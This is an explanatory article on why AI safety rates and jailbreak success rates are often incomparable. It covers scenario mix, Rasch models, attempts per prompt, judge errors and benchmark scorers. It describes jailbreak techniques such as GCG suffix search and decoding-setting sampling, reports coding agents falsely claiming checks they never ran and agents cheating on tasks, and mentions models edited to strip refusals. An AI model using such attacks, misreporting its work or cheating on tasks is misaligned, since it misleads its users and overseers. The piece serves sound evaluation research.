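# Comparing the safety behaviour of AI models that were tested on different scenarios

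## What a safety rate measures and when two rates can be compared

A safety rate is the share of test situations in which an AI model did something its testers count as unsafe, or the share in which it did not. The models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Testers run a model through a collection of *scenarios*, each of which may be a single prompt, a task with files and tools, or the opening of a longer conversation. A *judge* (a person, a program or another AI model) decides whether each response was unsafe. Testers use the rate to estimate the model's *propensity*, meaning how likely it is to behave in a given way when a scenario lets it choose.

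Most published rates concern refusal, deception or cheating. A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and testers often report it alongside the share of harmless requests that the model declines by mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document describing the model's tests at release, reports 99.8% safe responses for GPT-6 Astra and 94.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of severe biology requests. A deception rate measures how often a model makes misleading statements to the user, such as a coding agent's claim that it ran a check it never ran. On coding tasks chosen to tempt models into this, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol misreported about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra when both used their maximum reasoning effort. A cheating rate is the share of runs in which an agent completes a task by taking a shortcut it should not have taken.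 The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its own tests, averages this share over 25 scenarios and reports 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

People draw fairly large conclusions from such numbers. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compared models by the percentage of cybersecurity test runs in which they tried to cheat. Every model tried at least sometimes, and the more capable ones did not try noticeably more or less often. The institute inferred that how much a model cheats depends heavily on the details of its training, not just on its capability. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI ranked four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to break their safeguards reliably, and reported that two of them each broke for under $300.

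FAR.AI tested its four models under identical conditions. When readers compare two companies' system cards themselves, the models have often been tested under different conditions.

### Why two models often meet different scenarios

There are some good reasons to keep safety tests private. Gray Swan does so to keep its test items out of training data, since a model that has seen a test in training may pass it without being any safer elsewhere. NIST, the American standards institute, also considers held-out test sets worth preserving, and suggests that evaluators publish data on a representative subset of tasks instead. But nobody else can run a private test on a different model. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger Zvi complains that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly run their detailed suites on their own models, so readers often cannot tell whether a score is good.

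The datasets, policies and judges used in tests also change from one release to the next. Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests for Claude Sonnet 5 to follow what it describes as evolving threats, and added a suite on election integrity for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI retired two older tests of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads) because recent models had nearly stopped failing them. When OpenAI compares models within the Astra card, it gives fresh scores for the older ones, and it warns that scores from previous cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable".

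When an attacker is adaptive, the scenario develops during the test. OpenAI's multi-turn attackers probe a model, read its answers and change their strategy, so the model's answers partly determine the conversation it is tested on. Human attackers also adapt. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and the rate of successful breaks per attempt ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% among the ranked models. Those rates depend on both the models and what the participants chose to try on each.

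A published rate also depends on which result the developer chooses to report. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, Fortune (2026) highlighted the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", and quoted two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who noted that the system card does not always explain properly how the company ran its tests. Reporting only the best safety result would make a model look safer than it is. If a model misbehaves in 20% of scenarios, and its developer runs a test of 100 scenarios five times and reports the lowest rate, that rate will be about 15% on average, by chance alone.

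### Two models, two mixes

A difference in scenarios can badly distort a comparison of two models' safety rates, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are only two kinds of scenario: mild ones, which push a model weakly towards misbehaviour, and strong ones, which push it hard. Model A is safer than model B on both kinds, but A's testers happened to use mostly strong scenarios and B's testers mostly mild ones. A could therefore misbehave more often in its test than B does in its own.

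| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves in mild scenarios | 5% | 10% |
| Misbehaves in strong scenarios | 40% | 50% |
| Mild scenarios in its test | 20 | 80 |
| Strong scenarios in its test | 80 | 20 |
| Expected unsafe responses out of 100 | 1 + 32 = 33 | 8 + 10 = 18 |
| Rate on an even mix | 22.5% | 30% |

The published rates would be 33% for A and 18% for B, and a reader would conclude that A misbehaves nearly twice as often. On an even mix of the two kinds of scenario, the order reverses, with rates of 22.5% for A and 30% for B. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

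The 15-point gap has two parts. On A's test, B would have scored 42% (a fifth of 10% plus four fifths of 50%), which is 9 points worse than A. On its own test B scored 18%, which is 24 points lower than 42%, and this difference has nothing to do with A. A therefore looks 15 points worse than B, which is the 24 points against it minus the 9 in its favour.

More testing of the same kind would not help. With 10,000 scenarios per model in the same proportions, the rates would still be 33% and 18%, but the error bars would be much narrower, so the wrong conclusion would look better supported.

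### Estimands, confounding and overlap

Both percentages in the example are correct, but they estimate different quantities. Statisticians call the exact quantity that a rate estimates its *estimand*, which includes the population of scenarios and the rule for counting. A's 33% estimates the chance that A misbehaves in a scenario from a population in which four fifths of the scenarios are strong, and B's 18% estimates the chance that B misbehaves in a scenario from one in which one fifth are strong.

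Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, bring the term into AI safety testing with an example from medicine, a trial report that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. No statistical test could support the claim that the new treatment is better, because the two numbers estimate different things. The paper is about the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful goals for which an attack is judged to have obtained the unsafe response. They argue that to state what such a rate estimates, a tester has to specify what counts as success, a distribution over harmful goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works. Counting rules and errors by the judge can also make a comparison invalid, even when the goals match. In the comparison of A and B, the problem was the distribution over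 goals.

The choice of estimand, here the mix of scenarios that the rate describes, can affect the comparison a good deal. The even mix in the table is only one option. If real use were 98% mild, A would misbehave in 5.7% of cases and B in 10.8%, so B's rate would be nearly double A's. On strong scenarios alone, B's rate is only a quarter higher. A has the lower rate on any mix, but that would change if B misbehaved in 30% of strong scenarios instead of 50%. B would then be safer on an even mix (20% against 22.5%), and A would be safer when nine scenarios in ten are mild (8.5% against 12%). In that case, neither model could be called safer without specifying the population. OpenAI says that several of its test populations are unlike ordinary traffic, because it built them around cases that its existing models handled badly.

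*Confounding by scenario* is a difference between two models' rates that comes from the scenarios they were tested on and not from the models. The 24 points above are confounding. Correcting for it looks easy in the example, where the last line of the table comes from calculating each model's rate separately for mild and strong scenarios, then combining the rates with the same weights for both models. Hospital statisticians make a similar adjustment when patients differ in age or illness.

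This works only if both models were tested on every kind of scenario in the comparison, a condition called *overlap*. B was tested on only 20 strong scenarios, but that is enough to give some idea of how it behaves on them. If A had been tested only on strong scenarios and B only on mild ones, we would have just A's 40% and B's 10%. No choice of weights would make them comparable, because there would be no rate for B on strong scenarios to weight.

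Overlap also depends on how testers label the scenarios. If the scenarios that A's testers called strong were stronger than the ones B's testers called strong, the comparison within that category would still be confounded, and the table wouldn't show it. So testers need a way to measure how strongly each scenario pushes the model.

### Difficulty as a number

Educational testers faced this problem with examination questions, and the simplest of their solutions carries the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. It is an *item response model*, a statistical model that predicts each response from two things: where the test-taker stands, and how difficult the item is. For AI safety the test-taker is a model and the item is a scenario. In the notation used here,

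P(safe) = σ(θ − b)

where θ is the model's safety, b is the scenario's difficulty (how strongly it pushes models in general towards the unsafe response), and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When θ equals b the model responds safely half the time. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, use this formula for the refusal of harmful requests, and *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) describes it as the simplest form of the theory before adding further terms. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted item response models to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models.

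The units of θ and b are *logits*, or log-odds. The odds of a safe response are the probability of a safe response divided by the probability of an unsafe one, so 90% safe means odds of 9 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Rearranged, Rasch's formula is a subtraction:

ln[P(safe) / P(unsafe)] = θ − b

A probability of 50% is 0 logits, 73% is about 1, 88% is about 2 and 95% is about 3. Each step of one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The scale stretches the ends of the percentage range, where a one-point rise from 98% to 99% safe halves the number of unsafe responses.

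In the worked example, A is safe in 95% of mild scenarios (2.94 logits) and 60% of strong ones (0.41 logits). B is at 2.20 and 0 logits. A's lead is therefore 0.75 logits on mild scenarios and 0.41 on strong ones. Under the Rasch model the two leads should be equal, because the scenario's difficulty, b, cancels when one model's log-odds are subtracted from the other's on the same scenario. A real tester would hardly notice the difference between the leads here, since A's mild figure rests on one unsafe response out of 20. But the Rasch model does make a substantive assumption, that each scenario has a single difficulty which is the same for every model.

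*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) explains that the share of models that fail a scenario depends on which models were tested, so it should not be taken as the scenario's difficulty. A scenario that four out of ten very cautious models fail is harder than one that four out of ten reckless models fail, though the raw failure rate is 40% for both. The Rasch model accounts for this by estimating θ and b together, but it can do so only if the responses connect the models with one another.

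### Why separate scenario sets leave the difference open

Suppose A and B have no scenario in common. The formula predicts A's responses from θ_A − b for each scenario in A's set, and B's from θ_B − b for each scenario in B's set. Now choose any number c, and add it to A's safety and to the difficulty of every scenario that A met. For each of those scenarios,

(θ_A + c) − (b + c) = θ_A − b

so every predicted probability for A stays as it was. B's predictions stay the same as well, because neither θ_B nor the difficulty of any scenario that B met has changed. (This is the step that needs the sets to be separate. If B had met even one of A's scenarios, the difficulty of that scenario would have risen by c, and the prediction for B would have moved.) Yet the difference in safety between the models has gone from θ_A − θ_B to θ_A − θ_B + c, and c can be anything. The responses alone are exactly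 as compatible with A being much safer than B as with the opposite.

In the case without overlap, A was tested only on strong scenarios and was safe in 60%, while B was tested only on mild ones and was safe in 90%. If the two sets are equally difficult, B is safer by 1.79 logits. If A's scenarios are harder by 2.5 logits, A is safer by 0.71 logits. Both assumptions fit the observed rates equally well, and a million more responses from each model on its own set would not show which is correct.

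The point is an old one in educational testing. Linacre (2013), in *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, illustrates it with four people and four items. Two people answer items 1 and 2, the other two answer items 3 and 4, and each person gets one right. Their equal scores indicate equal ability only if the two pairs of items are equally difficult, and the data can't show whether they are. *Subset connectedness*, a manual page for the Rasch software Winsteps, gives a larger example. One student measures 2.34 logits above another in the same connected group. The same student appears to be 0.54 logits above someone in a separate group, but that figure is arbitrary. The problem is easy to miss because, according to the manual, the lack of connection between the groups doesn't affect the standard errors or the measures of fit.

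Even a fully connected test leaves one constant free, since adding c to every θ and every b also changes nothing. This doesn't affect comparisons because it shifts all the models equally, and analysts fix the constant by convention. Wang and colleagues, for example, require the θ values of their reference models to sum to zero. Separate scenario sets leave a second constant free, and this one is the difference that the tester wanted to know. Anyone who compares raw percentages from two different tests to decide which model is safer sets this constant implicitly, by assuming that the tests are equally difficult.

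### Three kinds of link

To fix the constant, a tester needs information that links the two sets of scenarios. This information can come from scenarios that both models were tested on, from scenario difficulties measured on other models, or from how the scenarios were sampled.

*Shared scenarios* are the most direct basis for comparison. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 50,319 internal coding tasks and counted 42 serious flags for the first and 66 for the second, without needing to estimate the difficulty of any task. Two otherwise separate sets can also be linked by a few common scenarios, called *anchors*, or indirectly, when model A shares some scenarios with a third model that shares others with model B. These comparisons assume that a shared scenario is equally difficult for both models. The responses also have to vary, because an anchor that both models always refuse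 gives almost no information about the difference between them. And the choice of scenarios must not favour one model. Suppose two models each fail a tenth of a large pool of prompts, each model always fails the same prompts, and the two sets of failures are unrelated. On a test made up of the first model's failures, the first model would fail 100% of the time and the second about 10%, although they are equally safe. The fixed jailbreak test in the Astra card has a similar bias, since its prompts came from attackers targeting earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says that the earlier models' lower scores on it are to be expected.

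A and B can take entirely different tests if the scenarios have *difficulties known from other models*. Evaluators first run a *reference panel*, a fixed group of models, on all the scenarios and estimate each scenario's difficulty, b, from the responses. Wang and colleagues use a panel of nine models with 40 attempts at each scenario, then hold the difficulties fixed and estimate only θ for a new model. This assumes that each scenario is as hard for the new model as it was for the panel, which is doubtful when the new model was trained very differently from the panel.

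*Random draws from one pool* make it unnecessary to measure difficulty. If chance alone decides which scenarios go to A and which to B, the two sets have the same difficulty on average, and the raw rates estimate the same quantity. This assumes that there was one pool and that nobody, whether attacker or tester, influenced which scenarios were drawn. Any two particular sets can still differ in difficulty, so a useful comparison can take many scenarios. With 100 draws for each model from an evenly mixed pool, the 7.5-point gap between A and B in the example would have a standard error of about 6 points, so B would quite often come out ahead. With 1,000 draws each, the standard error falls to about 2 points.

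## Jailbreak success rates compared between papers

A *jailbreak* is a way of getting a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. The attacker may reword the request, attach a string of characters to it, or change the model's settings. Papers on jailbreaks usually report an attack success rate, and readers compare these rates between papers to decide which attacks are strongest and which models are easiest to break. The rates can be incomparable even when papers use the same public collection of harmful prompts, as they often do. Papers differ in how many attempts they allow and how accurately their judges score responses, and some of the "harmful" prompts are harmless.

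In the 2024 workshop paper *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, a team of mostly Microsoft researchers generally advised against comparing attack success rates across time, settings or systems. But Chouldechova and colleagues later set out conditions under which such comparisons are sound.

### What a jailbreak rate estimates

A tester has to specify what counts as success, the distribution over harmful goals and the attacker's conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues call these three together a *probabilistic threat model*. One can think of the success criterion as an expert's ruling on whether a response violates a company's policy. The conditions cover what the attacker can see and change and what resources they have, for instance whether they develop the attack on the target model or on a different one. The threat model, together with a rule for combining several attempts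 at the same goal, determines α, the attack's true success probability against a given model. Testers can't observe α, so they estimate it with a finite list of prompts in place of the goal distribution and a judge in place of the expert.

On this account, two rates are comparable if they have both conceptual coherence and measurement validity. *Conceptual coherence* means that comparing the two values of α would make sense even if we knew them exactly. *Measurement validity* means that each reported rate measures its α. Running the same test on both models doesn't guarantee this, since the test may have been in one model's training data. Testers also don't always need the same test. For example, to assess the risk of toxic speech in both English and French, they need different prompts for each language, but the same definition of toxic speech.

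### One attempt against 392

The paper's main example of incoherence is a comparison of two attacks on the same model. In 2023 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, which leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. They compared it with GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which searches for a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, they reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their attack was more effective.

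The researchers used the same prompts and judge for both attacks but counted successes differently. For GCG, they ran 500 steps of the search on each prompt and generated one response with the final string. For Generation Exploitation, they generated eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per prompt, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. This is nearly the same as counting a prompt as broken if any of the 392 responses succeeded.

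Suppose that each attempt on a prompt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98. A prompt that works once in a hundred tries would almost certainly count as a success for Generation Exploitation but as a failure for an attack with one try. If every prompt had the same p, a p of 0.0056 would be enough to produce the reported success rate of 0.89. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have counted GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its search worked.

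To see what the extra attempts contributed, they reran the experiment with the original 100 prompts and drew 49 responses to each prompt under each setting. On the 13B model, the one-shot rate (the share of single responses that succeeded) stayed near 0.2 under nearly all settings, and changed only at the highest temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. The best-of-49 rate, which is the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses, climbed as the settings became more random. They concluded that the settings did little by themselves, and that the high rates came from combining random settings with many attempts. (On the smaller 7B model, the one-shot rate did rise noticeably with temperature.)

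The one-shot rate depends only on the average of p, the chance that a prompt succeeds on a single attempt, while the best-of-49 rate also depends on how p varies between prompts. Suppose the average is 0.2. If a fifth of the prompts always succeed and the rest never do, 49 attempts give a rate of 0.2, the same as one attempt. If every prompt has a 0.2 chance on each attempt, 49 attempts give a rate above 0.999. More random settings moved Llama 2 closer to the second case. Many prompts became less likely to succeed on a given attempt, but fewer had practically no chance.

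The number of attempts per prompt, like the mix of scenarios, is part of what a jailbreak success rate measures, and changing it can reverse a comparison between models. If one model always complies with 10% of prompts and never with the rest, and another complies with each prompt 1% of the time, their success rates with one attempt per prompt are 10% and 1%. With 100 attempts, the shares of prompts that succeed at least once are 10% and 63%. A developer worried about automated attacks would care more about the rates at 100 attempts, and one worried about casual misuse might care more about the rates at one.

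Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini had a lower success rate than another with one attempt per prompt, but a higher one by the fifteenth attempt.

### Converting between numbers of attempts

Putting the average success rate for one attempt into the formula as p gives too high a rate for several attempts, because it ignores the variation between prompts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for an older Anthropic model, which strong prompt injections broke 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. With p = 0.047, the formula would predict 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

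Feng and colleagues deal with this by describing the variation in p with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. It follows that, for large K, the share of prompts that have resisted every attempt shrinks in proportion to K^(−γ), where γ is a number that testers estimate from the data. If R is the observed rate after n attempts, the predicted rate after K attempts is

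1 − (1 − R)(n/K)^γ

They used 100 attempts per prompt to predict the success rates at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for a simpler method. For Opus 4.5, the rates at 10 and 100 attempts give a γ of about 0.25, which corresponds to a predicted success rate of about 79% at 1,000 attempts.

The method could convert two papers' rates to the same number of attempts, which would fix comparisons like the one between Generation Exploitation and GCG. But testers can't estimate γ from a single published rate. They need either the outcomes for each prompt or the rates at several values of K, and the estimate holds only for one combination of attack, model, judge and set of prompts.

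### Asking again as a baseline

Repeating a prompt raises the success rate even without a jailbreak, so an attack that gets many attempts should have to beat plain repetition. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) compared 17 jailbreak methods and allowed them about 50 attempts per prompt, but took only one response per prompt for its baseline, the rate without any jailbreak. For Llama 2 7B Chat, that baseline was 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave this model the same 160 prompts, unaltered, 50 times each at the very high temperature of 2.0, the rate rose to 83%. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on the model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so their rates aren't strictly comparable.

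Some of the 83% may be the judge's mistakes. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar experiment on Llama 2 7B with 50 different prompts and an ordinary temperature of 0.8. With one response per prompt, none of the 50 succeeded. With 100 responses per prompt, the success rate was 80% according to the classifier from Huang's study, which Chouldechova and colleagues had also used, but 50% according to a language model following detailed scoring instructions. The researchers' own informal reading gave about 42%, and some of the responses they inspected were incoherent. Even at 42%, repetition seems to break this model on many prompts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving the baseline as many attempts as the attack, so if an attack gets five responses per prompt, testers should also ask the unaltered question five times.

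Papers can use the same name for success rates that are counted differently. In some papers, "Top-1" is the share of prompts broken by at least one of several variants of an attack, while in others it is the success rate of the single variant that did best across all prompts. If two variants each break 30% of the prompts, with no overlap, the first method gives 60% and the second gives 30%. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports gaps of this kind for two families of attack, and warns that a developer who patches a model against the best variant may leave other prompts exposed.

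### "Harmful" prompts that break no policy

The baseline of 31% in *JailbreakRadar* was the lowest for any model in the study. The highest was 52%, for Vicuna 7B, and in some categories, such as adult content, the rates reached 80% to 94%. These rates are surprisingly high for prompts with no jailbreak. Either the models were very unsafe or the prompts were flawed.

*JailbreakRadar* used ten prompts for each of 16 kinds of violation, based on the usage policies of five AI providers. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that a model could answer many of them without violating any reasonable interpretation of those policies. For example, one of the adult-content prompts is a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

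*JailbreakRadar* cited success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the political activities category as evidence that jailbreaks defeat OpenAI's prohibition. A later review compared each of the category's ten prompts with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time, which prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials targeted at specific demographic groups. The review classed compliance as a clear violation for just one prompt, which asks how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages. It classed seven prompts as borderline and two as clearly not violations. Many of the problems come from prompts that begin "Can you", because a model can answer yes without doing the task. When one prompt asked whether Llama 3 could help produce a large number of campaign posts, the model requested more information and wrote no posts.

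Invalid prompts can also bias a comparison between models. If 40% of the prompts in a test are harmless, a model that answers only those would have a jailbreak success rate of 40%, while a model that refuses everything would have a rate of 0%. Both models refuse every harmful prompt, so the gap is due entirely to over-refusal. Testers can prevent this by checking beforehand that complying with each prompt would count as a success under their own criterion.

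The paper also warns against comparing a single model's rates across categories of harm. Test designers have rarely matched the categories for difficulty, so a higher rate for adult content than for hate speech may only mean that the adult-content prompts were easier. The comparison would make sense if both sets of prompts came from real use, because the rates would then show how often users get each kind of content when they ask for it.

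### Errors by the judge

Even with valid prompts and equal numbers of attempts, a judge can make one model look less safe than another. Let the true positive rate, TPR, be the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and the false positive rate, FPR, the share of failures that it wrongly counts. In a one-shot test a fraction α of the responses are real successes, and they contribute TPR·α to the reported rate. The other 1 − α are failures, and they contribute FPR·(1 − α). So

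expected rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with two equally unsafe models, called C and D here. The last two rows of the table include a correction explained below.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| True success probability, α | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's TPR | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected rate | 38 + 8 = 46% | 45 + 15 = 60% |
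| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 50% | 50% |
| Corrected with C's error rates for both | 50% | 73% |

D appears 14 points less safe only because the judge classifies its responses differently. The judge's overall accuracy is 80% for both, so reporting it wouldn't reveal the problem.

There is some evidence that real judges behave like this. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several judges with human labels on 6,642 responses. On responses to plain harmful prompts, one judge's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for Gemma-27B. People labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. These are difficult cases, so the figures understate how well judges do overall. But they suggest that a judge's accuracy on one model may not carry over to another.

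If testers know the error rates, they can solve the equation for α:

α = (rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For C this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5, and for D it gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. Testers estimate TPR and FPR by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels on a sample of responses.

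The correction needs many human labels, because dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies any error in the estimates. If people label 100 successes and 100 failures for each of C and D, the corrected difference between the models has a margin of error of about ±13 points by Lee and colleagues' variance formula, however many prompts the main test used. That is almost as large as the spurious gap. Ten times as many labels would reduce the margin to about ±4 points.

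Estimating the judge's error rates on one model and using them for all requires fewer human labels, but it can make the comparison worse. In the example, applying C's error rates to D would widen the false gap from 14 points to 23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar result in real data on biology exam questions, where the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with the true difference well outside the confidence interval. Separate error rates gave an interval too wide to be useful, from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, because the judge's verdicts barely separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones and the formula was dividing by a number close to zero. The most successful method started from human labels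 for each model and used the judge only to refine the estimates. It put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points. With a judge this poor, testers should probably label more responses by hand or make a weaker claim.

All of this assumes one response per prompt. With repeated attempts, false positives accumulate just as real successes do. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of failed responses and its errors are independent, it would count about 39.5% of prompts as broken after 50 attempts and 98% after 392, even if no attempt succeeded. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate relied on sampling very many responses, and it had the lowest rate once the researchers corrected for false positives. Testers who report best-of-K rates therefore need to validate the judge on the whole procedure, including the choice of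 the best response, as well as on single responses.

### What testers should report

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define exactly what they are measuring and choose quantities whose comparison would support their claim. Testers should check that complying with each prompt would be a success for the attacker. They should report the judge's performance separately for each model and, where relevant, each attack, and correct the rates statistically when the judge's errors differ significantly.

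Readers can rarely make these corrections after a paper is published. The team reviewed the literature and found that papers often defined the success rate ambiguously and that published code often omitted the calculation. They ran their own experiments because the existing logs weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. If authors published every response with its prompt, settings and verdict, other researchers could recount the successes for a different number of attempts, drop invalid prompts, or apply a better judge.

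The paper's criticism applies to *red teaming* (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) that produces rates for comparison. Much red teaming only looks for examples of failure, which doesn't require comparable rates. One genuine set of dangerous instructions shows that a model can produce them, whether it took one attempt or 392. The developer can then start fixing the problem without knowing how other models would do.

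## Five harm benchmarks with prompts and scorers exchanged

When two jailbreak papers report different results for the same model, the cause may be the prompts or the judge, and the published rates don't show which. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured the two separately, using five public benchmarks of harmful requests: HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions. All five base their harm categories on the usage policies of major AI providers, so one might expect their results to agree. The researchers split each benchmark into its prompts and its *scorer*, meaning the judge model with its instructions, rubric, scale and any examples. They then graded the responses to every set of prompts with every scorer.

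### Why the parts have to be exchanged

In ordinary use, each set of prompts comes with its own scorer. Suppose, to simplify, that a model's unsafe rate is a sum:

rate = average + prompt effect + scorer effect

Adding a constant to the effect of a benchmark's prompts and subtracting it from the effect of its scorer leaves every predicted rate unchanged, as with two models that share no scenarios. Results from the five benchmarks as released therefore can't separate the two effects, however many models take the tests.

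A *crossed design* combines every set of prompts with every scorer, so their effects can be separated. When two scorers grade the same responses, any difference in their scores is due to the scorers, not the prompts. Five sets of prompts and five scorers make 25 combinations, only five of which are benchmarks as released.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell used 13 open models. Four were ordinary chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three were "abliterated" (edited to remove their tendency to refuse), and six were popular fine-tuned versions, some for finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded that same answer, so random variation in the answers can't explain why scorers disagree.

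| Scorer | What it looks for | Average on its own prompts | Unsafe rate on the ForbiddenQuestions prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Some level of answer | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| StrongREJECT | A specific, convincing answer | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| HarmEval | Anything of ethical concern | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| HEx-PHI | Compliance that violates policy | 2.5 on a scale of 1 to 5 | 0.29 |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 0.20 | 0.12 |

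The last column covers a single set of responses, rated 12% or 97% unsafe depending on the scorer. The column before it gives results for the benchmarks as released, which can be misleading about their individual prompts and scorers. JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT report almost the same average as released, but on identical responses StrongREJECT's scorer gives a rate nearly four times as high. HarmEval looks much harsher than StrongREJECT as released, but its scorer is more lenient on the identical responses. StrongREJECT grades from 0 to 1, so its two figures may not be strictly comparable. Prompt and scorer effects probably don't just add up, since a scorer can be strict about one kind of request and lenient about another.

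### Which matters more

When the scorer changed and the prompts stayed fixed, a model's unsafe rate had a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points, compared with 9.9 points when the prompts changed and the scorer stayed fixed. The scorer made the larger difference for only eight of the 13 models, and the statistical test was borderline (p = 0.05, one-sided). Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

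It also depends on which scorers are in the study. The five rates in the last column of the table have a standard deviation of 0.32, but this falls to 0.14 without the ForbiddenQuestions scorer. That scorer marks nearly everything unsafe whichever prompts it gets, so the researchers left it out when they compared models. It is safer to conclude that both sources are large. If one model scores 10 points better on one benchmark than another model does on a different benchmark, either source alone could account for the gap.

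JailbreakBench's scorer varied least across prompt sets (0.056, against 0.142 for StrongREJECT's), which the researchers attribute to its strict requirement for specific harmful details. This may also be partly because a scorer that rarely marks anything unsafe has little room to vary. The scorers' results differed most on HarmEval's prompts, which its designers had selected with a toxicity classifier. Such a classifier detects offensive phrasing rather than requests with a clear right response.

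### Models in the middle of the ranking

A scorer that is equally harsh on every model doesn't change their ranking. Khan and Hadfield-Menell therefore ranked the 13 models under each combination of prompts and scorer, from 1 for the least safe to 13 for the safest. Gemma 2 always ranked between 11th and 13th, and two of the abliterated models stayed between first and fourth. Ranks in the middle were much less stable. One finance model moved across nine places, and another finance model and a medical one each moved across six.

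Almost any of these benchmarks would distinguish a model that refuses nearly everything from one that refuses nearly nothing. People who compare leading models are usually looking for smaller differences. The study included no large commercial models, so it can't show how much their rankings would change, but models with similar safety are most likely to change places in the rankings.

### Whether benchmarks agree about a kind of harm

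An overall ranking can also hide disagreement about particular harms. To look for such disagreement, the researchers used a method from psychology. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, pointed out that every test score reflects both the trait being tested and the method of testing. Teachers' ratings of pupils' honesty and courtesy may correlate because the same teacher gave both, rather than because honest pupils are courteous. To separate trait from method, a researcher has to measure several traits by several methods.

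In this study, the traits are categories of harm and the methods are benchmarks. Each category has two average correlations between model rankings. The first is between rankings for that category in different benchmarks, and the second is between rankings for that category and for other categories in the same benchmark. If benchmarks measure fraud as a distinct trait, fraud rankings from different benchmarks should agree more than fraud and malware rankings from the same benchmark.

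| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
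| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

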